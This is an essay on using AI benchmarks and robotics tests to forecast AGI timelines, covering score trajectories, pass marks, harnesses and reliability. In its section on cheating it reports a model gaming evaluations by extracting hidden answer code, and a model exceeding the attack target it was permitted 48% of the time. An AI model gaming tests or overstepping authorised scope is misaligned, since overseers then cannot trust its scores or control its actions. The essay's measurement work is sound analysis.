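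As with the Winograd schemas, a forecaster can learn more from how AI passes a test than from how few people could pass it. But even if the AI uses a general method, she can't tell from that when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky points out that we would need to watch something like a thousand Earths to know whether a computer champion at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

Yang-Hui He recalls a 2020 forecast by the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who reasoned that because computers beat people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, they should beat people at proving theorems by 2030. Audiences took the forecast as a joke because it relied on only two data points, but it now looks too cautious. It may have done well because a computer can check the result in all three tasks.

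### What happened to the hardest maths tests

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Yang-Hui He, who later wrote problems for it, says the organisers expected AI to score no more than 5% on the first three tiers for years. Within months, AI was scoring 10–25%.

Epoch AI responded with Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. Its description said some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". The first and last scores below come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位). The others come, in order, from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, *AI co-mathematician*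 (2026) and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

| Date | System | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% (corrected problems) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (corrected problems) |

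Part of the jump between May and June probably came from Epoch AI's corrections to faulty problems, but the rise still surprised people who followed the scores closely. In February 2026, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year, and their median forecast was in the sixties.

Careful study of current models didn't give much warning either. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model on at least one run. It estimated that this share would stay below 70% even if all these models were run repeatedly. That may have been true of those models, but Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 about eight months later.

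The scores did coincide with real mathematical research. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists several open problems that AI helped to settle in 2026. The first was the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI announced on 20 May that an AI had disproved it, and the best score on Tier 4 that month was 48%. Anyone waiting for a score of 90% as a warning that AI would soon make mathematical discoveries would have got the warning too late.

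Saturating Tier 4 also didn't mean that AI could do most of a mathematician's job. Yang-Hui He reads the scores as showing that AI can solve a generic, well-defined research problem 90% of the time. But Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems, mostly conjectures associated with Erdős, and asked for proofs or disproofs verified in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none. These problems were unusually hard, because Bloom had picked them for their interest and difficulty. Still, Tier 4 differs from research because the people who wrote its problems already knew the answers and made sure a computer could check each one.

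That format also allows shortcuts. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said in QbitAI that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, is a cleaner case because judges mark full proofs. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, enough for a silver medal, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. Greg Burnham says in the interview published by Epoch AI that Google's 2025 solutions were submitted anonymously and marked through the same process as the students'.

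In early 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fairly smooth progress, gave about an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, gave at least 16%. The gold medal surprised both, but the likelihood ratio between their views was only about 2, so the result should barely have helped an onlooker decide whose view of AI was right.

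Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many subjects, came out in early 2025, when the best models scored below 10%. Its makers thought scores above 50% were plausible by the end of that year. They also said a high score would show that a model can answer closed questions at an expert level, but would not alone suggest AGI or the ability to do independent research. The exam could still distinguish between models in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reported that the newer model scored five points higher.

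Tom Adamczewski says that if somebody had told him in 2020 that AI would answer questions like those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than he had seen by the time models scored 50%. Burnham replies that people invested enormous sums in AI partly because of results like these, so the tests did indicate something big. They may both be right, but a forecaster who had used GPQA to predict when AI would replace office workers would have picked too early a date.

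### Puzzles that AI fails and people don't

Some designers instead look for puzzles that people find easy. The AI researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet meant the first version to be a very basic test, so failing it would show that a system had almost no ability to adapt to new problems, while passing would show only that it had some.

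ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same type. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, and the average person got 60%. OpenAI's o3 model, which had scored 53% on the first version at its medium setting, scored 3% on the second.

Some people took this as evidence against near-term AGI. They argued that o3 failed at problems most people find manageable, that models had improved only somewhat in the previous two years, and that nothing suggested they would close such a wide gap in the next five. One critic replied that the puzzles seemed to have been picked to defeat language models, and that they should hardly change a forecaster's timeline unless she believed rotating abstract shapes was important for practical work.

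The reply is Yudkowsky's selection argument in reverse. Suppose AI has an ability of 90, and a designer searches for tasks that look as though they need only 60 but that AI still fails. She will find only tasks that actually need more than 90. Anyone who judges the tasks by how they look will conclude that AI is below 60. A low score when such a test comes out reflects the search for things AI can't do, and is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving.

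Later scores contradicted the prediction of slow progress. By February 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, had verified that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the average person's score. Less than a year earlier, o3 had scored 3%. The claim that o3 was not AGI still looks correct.

People who made the argument from o3's score often added that a pass would not be evidence of AGI. They can reasonably say that a system must pass ARC-AGI-2 to count as AGI and that passing isn't enough. But a forecaster's estimate before the test should equal the average of her estimates after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is. So if a fail would lengthen her timeline, a pass should shorten it.

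The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It puts an AI into game-like environments with no instructions, so the AI has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve essentially all the environments. The score also depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with a person, because a system that tries everything at random might eventually succeed without understanding much.

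| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The March score comes from the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the July scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's score comes from the standard setup. Astra got 99.9% on another setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

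In spring 2026, AI did better than most people on ARC-AGI-2 but still scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3, although both tests were about adapting to unfamiliar problems. A forecaster who followed only one of them would have missed this difference. The change in scores after launch was more informative than the first score, but it can also mislead, because companies can train on similar puzzles once a format is public. Chollet has argued that companies often fix well-known mistakes without improving a model's general reasoning.

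The foundation doesn't treat the new scores as a sign that AGI has arrived. It says the puzzles take place in closed, predictable environments and leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

### Ordinary computer work

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by choosing easy tasks that people do at work. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an AI can operate a computer. In results from June 2026, 20.6% of its tasks were completed in full, when Claude Fable 5 was scoring 88% on research-level mathematics.

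The newer figures are higher. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% for the model at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores may not be comparable with the June figure, because a score that gives partial credit will be higher than the share of tasks completed in full. An employer would care about that difference, since somebody has to find and finish whatever the AI left undone.

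The cost of running AI models has fallen faster than their scores have risen. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol came within 2.1 points of Astra on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly a seventh of the cost. For someone forecasting when companies will replace office staff, the lower cost might matter more than a few extra points on the best score.

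Computer work is also a better guide to office jobs than ARC-AGI because it is part of those jobs. An accountant needs to be able to use accounting software, but can keep the books without being able to solve ARC-AGI's grid puzzles.

### When human-hard tests are worth watching

The best argument for human-hard tests is that AI models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is why a single number like the Epoch Capabilities Index can describe models reasonably well. A forecaster could therefore learn something about a model's ability to do office work from its maths score, even though few office jobs involve research mathematics.

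Astra's scores give a rough idea of how far apart a model's skills can be. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it 170 on a version of the index based on maths benchmarks and 164 on one based on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, at 167. The overall index rises by about 14 points a year, so Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress, if a point means the same on each scale. That is small for a forecast covering decades. But computers can often check the answers in both fields, so the gap between mathematics and management is probably larger.

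Correlations between benchmarks can also be misleading because nearly everything about AI improves with time. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but a girl who is tall for her age doesn't necessarily know more words than her classmates. Similarly, a forecaster needs to know whether AI that is *ahead of schedule* in mathematics is usually ahead elsewhere, and a high correlation between benchmarks across old and new models doesn't show this.

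She doesn't need any correlation if the hard task is part of the event she is forecasting. Suppose she wants to know when AI will automate AI research. Making a model's training code run faster is hard for most people, and research engineers are paid to do it. If AI can do it reliably, it can do part of their job, even if it does badly at grid puzzles. Burnham similarly advises designers to choose tasks that people care about in themselves, so that nobody has to generalize far from the result.

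## Tasks that need a body

A company could replace its accountants with software alone, but it would need robots to replace its cleaners. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was very hard. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He thought abstract reasoning seems hard to us mainly because it evolved so recently that we are still bad at it.

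People asked to name the least impressive task that AI won't manage soon tend to name physical tasks. The panelist who named the dishwasher gave a safer answer than the one who named Winograd schemas, because nine years later robots still fail at the dishwasher task most of the time. But a robot can fail for reasons that have little to do with how clever AI is, so a forecaster needs to know why it failed.

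### What holds robots back

The first obstacle is hardware. The home robots that the company Physical Intelligence tested in 2025 had two arms, each with a simple pincer. Such pincers make it hard to pick up a wet glass, whatever software controls the arm.

Data on physical tasks is also scarce. Language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet, but nobody has recorded a comparable amount of gripping and lifting. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a model to tidy homes. The company had about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in around 100 homes, which is about as long as a person is awake in 25 days. Most of the training examples (97.6% in the first phase) came from other sources, such as other kinds of robots and captioned pictures from the web.

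Safety is also a constraint, because a robot that drops a pan of hot oil can't undo the damage the way a chatbot can rewrite a bad paragraph. People therefore have to supervise the robot and limit what it tries.

Robot trials are slow and expensive. A software agent can attempt a programming task thousands of times overnight, but a person has to reset the scene after each robot attempt, for example by putting dirty dishes back. This leaves researchers with small samples. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

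A robot test can be worthless for forecasting when AI will replace accountants if hardware is what holds the robot back. For example, if robots can't empty a dishwasher because their grippers are inadequate, they may be no more likely to succeed by the date the forecaster checks on short AI timelines than on long ones.

### Coffee, dishes and housework

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a robot walks into an ordinary American home it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It would have to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The dishwasher test requires less searching but more careful handling, since the robot mustn't break anything.

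Steve Newman, who wrote the fast and slow scenarios, has proposed a harder test in which a robot goes into a random house, does the laundry, cleans up and cooks a meal, then repeats this in several other houses. It gets about as much help as a house-sitter would, such as a short conversation about where things are and any quirks of the oven. Newman likes this test because it is clear without being artificial. Using several houses stops a company from rehearsing in one kitchen until the robot gets it right.

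### How far robots had got by late 2026

Black and colleagues came closest to Newman's conditions. They took their robots to three real homes that were not in the training data and told them to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They report that the robots succeeded consistently at these jobs, which took about two to five minutes. In mock homes, a model trained in 104 other locations did about as well as one trained in the test homes, which suggests that an unfamiliar room was no longer the main difficulty.

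The scoring was generous, though, because it roughly measured the share of steps completed. A robot that put half the dishes in the sink every time would average about 50% without ever clearing a kitchen.

A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the company's own report on its newer model, made bigger claims. It says the model can reliably use an espresso machine, fold laundry and take out a trash bag without extra training for each task, and can follow open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. It also reports that the model folded a T-shirt using a type of robot that had never been trained on laundry, and matched the first attempts of skilled people controlling that robot remotely.

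Other researchers' results from October and November 2026 are less encouraging. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) and *MobiAgent* (2026) used real robots, the latter on a longer cleaning job. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) reports one system's results in simulated kitchens, and *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot programs on simulated layouts withheld until the test.

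| Task | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a dirty spot off a toilet | Real robot | 60% |
| Open a door, throw away bottles and clean a table | Real robot | 20% |
| Load a dishwasher | Simulated kitchen | 23% |
| Set up a mug for coffee | Simulated kitchen | 17% |
| Stack bowls | Hidden simulated layout | 86% |
| Fold clothes | Hidden simulated layout | 59% |
| Make toast | Hidden simulated layout | 29% |

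None of these tests took place in a series of strangers' homes, so the robots would probably do worse at Newman's task. The 20% score on the longer cleaning job came from a system built on the 2025 Physical Intelligence model, with extra training for each skill. The original model scored 0% on that job, although it had tidied unfamiliar homes in the company's own tests. The robot and the tasks differed between the two tests, so the results are compatible, but they show how much a robot's reputation can depend on who chooses the test.

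Robots do much better at single movements. In the same simulated kitchens, the system moved objects from the sink to the counter 97% of the time and opened drawers 73% of the time. Longer jobs go wrong because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps only about 35% of the time, unless it can notice and fix its mistakes. Help with a single mistake can make a large difference. The toilet-cleaning robot's score rose from 60% to 70% when the researchers ignored barely visible spots, which they blamed mainly on the hardware. It rose to 90% when a person could also free the robot once if it got stuck.

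Physical skills can also improve quickly. In *PyRUA-REAL*, after an automated process rewrote the robot programs, success at stacking bowls rose from 0% to 86%, while success at making toast stayed at 29%. A forecaster who wants to know when robots will do housework can therefore choose from many tests near the limit of what robots can do now.

### Self-driving cars

Driving is the physical task with the longest record of public forecasts. In 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of roughly 2,850 miles while they worked the pedals. Despite that high percentage, autonomous driving was not close to being solved.

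| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012: Google co-founder Sergey Brin says ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| 2016: Elon Musk says a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| 2019: Musk says there will be over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

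Newman contrasts forecasts for driving with those for exams and games, where AI has mostly succeeded sooner than people expected. He thinks the difference arises because driving is a real job in an uncontrolled environment.

Reliability has been a harder problem for self-driving cars than movement. A car is a fairly simple robot whose only essential movements are steering, accelerating and braking, and companies can collect enormous amounts of driving data, so Moravec's paradox doesn't explain the difficulty well. Epoch AI calls autonomous vehicles a classic example of work that demands a very high success rate, though it says the right figure is often unclear.

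American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each road death. A company that counted only deaths would need to drive its cars about 240 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that they were at least this safe. A demonstration drive of a few hundred miles provides almost no evidence about the rate of such a rare event. An AI that made legal or medical decisions might face the same problem even without a body, so the slow progress of self-driving is only partly evidence about robots.

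### Two definitions of general AI

The forecasting site Metaculus has two popular questions about general AI, and only the stricter one requires a robot. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) uses the easier standard. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the stricter question's criteria. Both standards include a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.

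| Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|
| Passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only contest | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose it |
| Scores 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas | Averages 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject in Manifold's version |
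| Beats 75% of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, from images of the pages | Solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each |
| Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

In each case a single system has to do everything, so a company can't combine a chatbot with an unrelated assembly robot. But the robot only has to build the car once, which is much less than Newman asks for. A robot might do that years before anyone would trust it to work in their kitchen.

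These are the median forecasts from three copies of the Metaculus pages:

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

The gap reflects differences in the other requirements as well as the time that forecasters expect robotics to lag behind thinking, so its narrowing by two and a half years in a single year doesn't show that the lag shrank by that much. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) asks about a test much like the one in the stricter definition, with no robot. In August 2025 its median was March 2029, seventeen months later than the October 2025 median for weakly general AI. The harder conversation could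 therefore account for about a quarter of the 2025 gap. The comparison is rough, since only 174 people had answered the Turing test question, compared with about 1,700 for weakly general AI.

Subtracting the time forecast for the conversation requirement does not show how much the robot requirement adds, because a list of requirements takes longer to meet than any one of them. If four requirements are independent and equally likely to be met by 2030, each needs an 84% chance for all four to have a 50% chance. Adding a requirement can make the median forecast later even if people expect AI to meet that requirement fairly soon.

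### How a joint requirement hides progress

Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of meeting all the cognitive requirements by 2030 and a 30% chance of meeting the robot requirement. If the two are independent, the chance of meeting both is

0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, or 24%.

She then sees excellent news about reasoning and raises the cognitive part to 95%. Her forecast for the whole rises only to

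0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, or 28.5%.

A fifteen-point rise in the cognitive part has raised the combined forecast by 4.5 points. The same rise in the robot part instead, from 30% to 45%, would have raised it from 24% to 36%. The combined forecast is more sensitive to changes in whichever part is less likely, so someone who looks only at the combined forecast could miss a large change in the other part.

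The result of a combined test is uninformative in the same way. Suppose 2030 ends and she learns only that no system has met both requirements. Her probability that AI has met the cognitive part should fall only from 80% to 74%, because the robot is the more likely reason for the failure. By the measure used for the bookkeeping test, the combined result gives her 0.09 bits of information about the cognitive part, an eighth of what she would learn by checking that part directly.

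The two requirements are probably not independent. Ai and colleagues built their robot model on a model already trained on language and images, so better general AI can lead to better robots. If AI met the robot requirement only in futures where it also met the cognitive one, the chance of meeting both would be 30% rather than 24%. Better reasoning couldn't raise that chance above 30% unless she became more optimistic about robots.

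### Whether to include the robot

The case for leaving out physical tasks is strongest when forecasting the automation of AI research. That research consists largely of reading, writing code and running experiments on computers, so AI might automate most of it while robots are still clumsy at housework. If a forecaster waited for a robot to make coffee, AI research could already be automated by then. Robots might even pass the coffee test only because automated research had improved them.

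Much of the economy is physical. Epoch AI says that, by some measures, people can do only about 35% of tasks in the US economy remotely. Some of the other 65% just require a person to be present, but others are manual, such as nursing, building, cooking and repairs. Anyone forecasting that AI will soon transform the whole economy has to explain who or what will do this work.

Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to have severe effects on the world, and that even an AI that could do most cognitive tasks would leave a long tail of tasks requiring humans. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics' view that AI needs physical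 abilities may explain part of that difference, though the institute says the question needs more research.

The worried group could reply that an AI with money doesn't need a body, because it can pay people to do physical work. That seems right for many purposes, such as renting a laboratory or having a machine repaired. The reply is weaker if the AI needs millions of workers or if people refuse to cooperate. The more convincing a forecaster finds the reply, the less weight they should give household robots in a forecast of AI's influence.

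Whether to include a robot test depends on the event being forecast. AI that could replace a company's programmers doesn't need a robot. High-level machine intelligence would need one because its definition covers every task. A forecaster predicting it should estimate the robotics part separately, then combine it with the rest. If the forecast is about AI that replaces cleaners, a housework test closely resembles the job.

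A household test involves some thinking, such as guessing which drawer holds the coffee, and a forecaster can examine that part separately. Ai and colleagues had a person talk their robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, so the robot only had to carry out the movements. It would be just as easy to do the reverse and have an AI look at a stranger's kitchen through a camera and tell a person what to do next. If the coffee got made, any remaining difficulty would be in the robot's control of its body.

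## Setting the pass mark

After choosing a task, the forecaster has to set the pass mark. People who argue about whether AI has passed a test often agree about what the AI did and disagree about the mark.

### False alarms and missed warnings

AI will meet a low mark early, which leaves plenty of time to prepare, but the target event may still be far off. Meeting a high mark is stronger evidence that the event is near, but it leaves less time to do anything about it. Four things can happen by the check date:

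| | Target event comes soon | Target event comes much later or never |
|---|---|---|
| AI meets the mark | Useful warning, if there is still time to prepare | False alarm |
| AI misses the mark | Missed warning | Correct reassurance |

The best pass mark depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For example, the owner of an accountancy firm has to decide whether to keep hiring trainees. A false alarm would lead her to stop hiring and run short of staff, while a missed warning would lead her to train people for jobs that are about to disappear. She thinks short and long timelines are equally likely, and she considers three marks for the bookkeeping test, in which an AI keeps a small firm's books for three months. The percentages are invented, as before.

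| Mark | Pass if short | Pass if long | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed warning | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten corrections | 95% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.21 bits |
| No corrections | 80% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.28 bits |
| No corrections at any of ten firms | 40% | 2% | 1% | 30% | 0.19 bits |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should choose "no corrections", which gives her a 20% chance of making one or the other, compared with 27.5% for the easier mark and 31% for the harder one. But the easier mark is best if a missed warning is five times as bad as a false alarm, and the harder one is best if the reverse is true.

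This is because she should stop hiring once her probability of short timelines is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed warning)

If a missed warning is five times as bad as a false alarm, this threshold is 17%. The "no corrections" mark is the most informative of the three, but it can't affect her decision in this case, because even a fail leaves her at 20%, above the threshold. A fail on the easier mark would take her down to 9%, and she would keep hiring. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed warning, the threshold is 83%. A pass with no corrections takes her only to 80%, but a pass at all ten firms takes her to 95%.

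She also has to compare the lead time with the time she needs to prepare. If her trainees sign three-year contracts, a correct warning one year ahead is not much better than none.

### How reliable the AI must be

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how much later AI will meet a stricter pass mark. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The first is about 11 times the second, a gap of about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, AI will reach 80% success on tasks of nearly five hours about 14 months after it reached 50%. If they double every seven months, it will take about 24 months.

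The 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days respectively, according to Kwa and colleagues. That pattern broke with Opus 4.5. According to a comment in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, the 50% horizon jumped, with huge error bars, while the 80% horizon had barely moved since the previous record-holder, staying between 27 and 32 minutes.

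The 80% horizon soon caught up. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) puts Claude Mythos's horizon at around 17 hours for 50% success, around 3 hours for 80% and 4 minutes for 99%. The first two differ by a factor of just under six, within the usual range of four to six. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, but the 14-month wait was probably too long. A factor of four to six means a wait of 8 to 10 months with a four-month doubling time.

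Waiting for near-perfect reliability takes much longer. Seventeen hours is about eight doublings of four minutes, which take 32 months at four months each. According to the same post, GPT-4, released three years earlier, succeeded at 29% of four-minute tasks. But a small set of tasks can't measure such high reliability well. To show with 95% confidence that an AI succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row.

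Forecasters can misread a missed mark if they ignore how fast the trend is moving. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against one of the growth models in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of fast progress. That model implied four hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. None did, but an eightfold gap is only three doublings, and Claude Mythos Preview reached three or four hours a few months later.

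How reliable the AI must be depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily somebody can catch it. A programmer can use an AI that fails half the time if she can immediately tell when it has failed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin warns against reading too much into even the 80% figures, partly because very few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes. At work, one wrong command might delete a customer's records. A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's, since two checks that each miss 10% of mistakes would together miss only 1%. But an AI that checks its own work may repeat its original misunderstanding.

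The mark also has to specify how many attempts the AI gets and how they count. An AI with a 50% chance of success on each of five independent attempts at a task has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 3% chance of succeeding every time. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt could be from 62.5% to 91%, depending on how much the questions varied in difficulty for it.

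### What the AI may use

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and its task. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's tools, which keep the model's earlier reasoning and compress long conversations. A forecaster who had set a pass mark of 80% without naming a harness couldn't have said whether Astra passed.

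The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's tools even when reasoning effort was set to none. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect, with GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

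Comparisons across harnesses then spread through the press. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because every model works under the same conditions. A company that wants to replace its programmers will use whatever tools work best, so someone forecasting when companies will do this should allow the best tools available in the test. Whichever setup the forecaster chooses, she should keep it fixed until the check date.

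A test's spending limit can affect scores as much as the tools it allows. ARC Prize (2025) reports that the top entry in a 2025 contest on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, and that nobody won the grand prize. By February 2026, a commercial model had scored 77% on those puzzles outside the contest. A pass mark with a tight budget shows when an ability becomes cheap, which helps forecast when companies will adopt it. A pass mark meant to forecast when the ability first exists should allow a generous budget.

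### What to do about cheating

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method to raise its score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

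| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If the pass mark is 24 hours, Sol fails under the first rule and passes under the other two. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

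None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats at a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for finding bugs in tests. Excluding the runs where models cheated removed all the data on several of the long tasks METR most needed. For a forecast about replacing programmers, cheating should probably count as failure, because an employer can't use a program that passes the tests without working.

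That choice means a later model could pass just by behaving better. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond the target they have permission to attack. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. If the same change happened on METR's tasks, the time horizon could rise sharply with little change in skill. Testers should therefore publish the number of cheating runs next to the score. They should also publish the instructions they gave the model, since METR thinks the wording can affect how often models cheat.

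Leaving out runs for other reasons can also shift a comparison. OpenAI's newest model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, but its score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable had scored 60% on the 113, counting the other nine as failures would have lowered its score to 55.6%.

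### Broken tasks

A pass mark of 90% means little if the scorer rejects correct answers to a tenth of the tasks. A perfect AI would then get 90%, and one that solves 95% of the other tasks would get 85.5% and fail. An AI could only get above 90% by luck or by having seen the expected answers in training, so scores near the top partly measure memory.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, turned out to have this fault. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems, about 82 of them, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set, so an AI that solved every problem correctly but failed the faulty tests would score about 84%. The audit also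 found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

AI 2027 used this benchmark as a milestone. In August 2025, another commenter in tdo's thread noted that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of that month, and that the best score was about 75%. The shortfall may still be evidence about the pace of progress, but 85% was slightly higher than a model could be expected to score through correct work alone.

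Mathematics tests have the same problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43.

A scorer can also be too generous. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so that figure needs comparing with the rejection rate for human code. Having skilled people take the test first helps with both faults, because their score shows what a good worker can get.

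### Passing without the ability

In 2023 Steve Newman proposed four criteria for a good milestone. It should be clear and easy to judge, and it should matter to the progress or effects of AI. It should directly measure what people care about, because a stand-in that works for humans may not work for AI. And AI shouldn't be able to pass it in a trivial way that misses the point.

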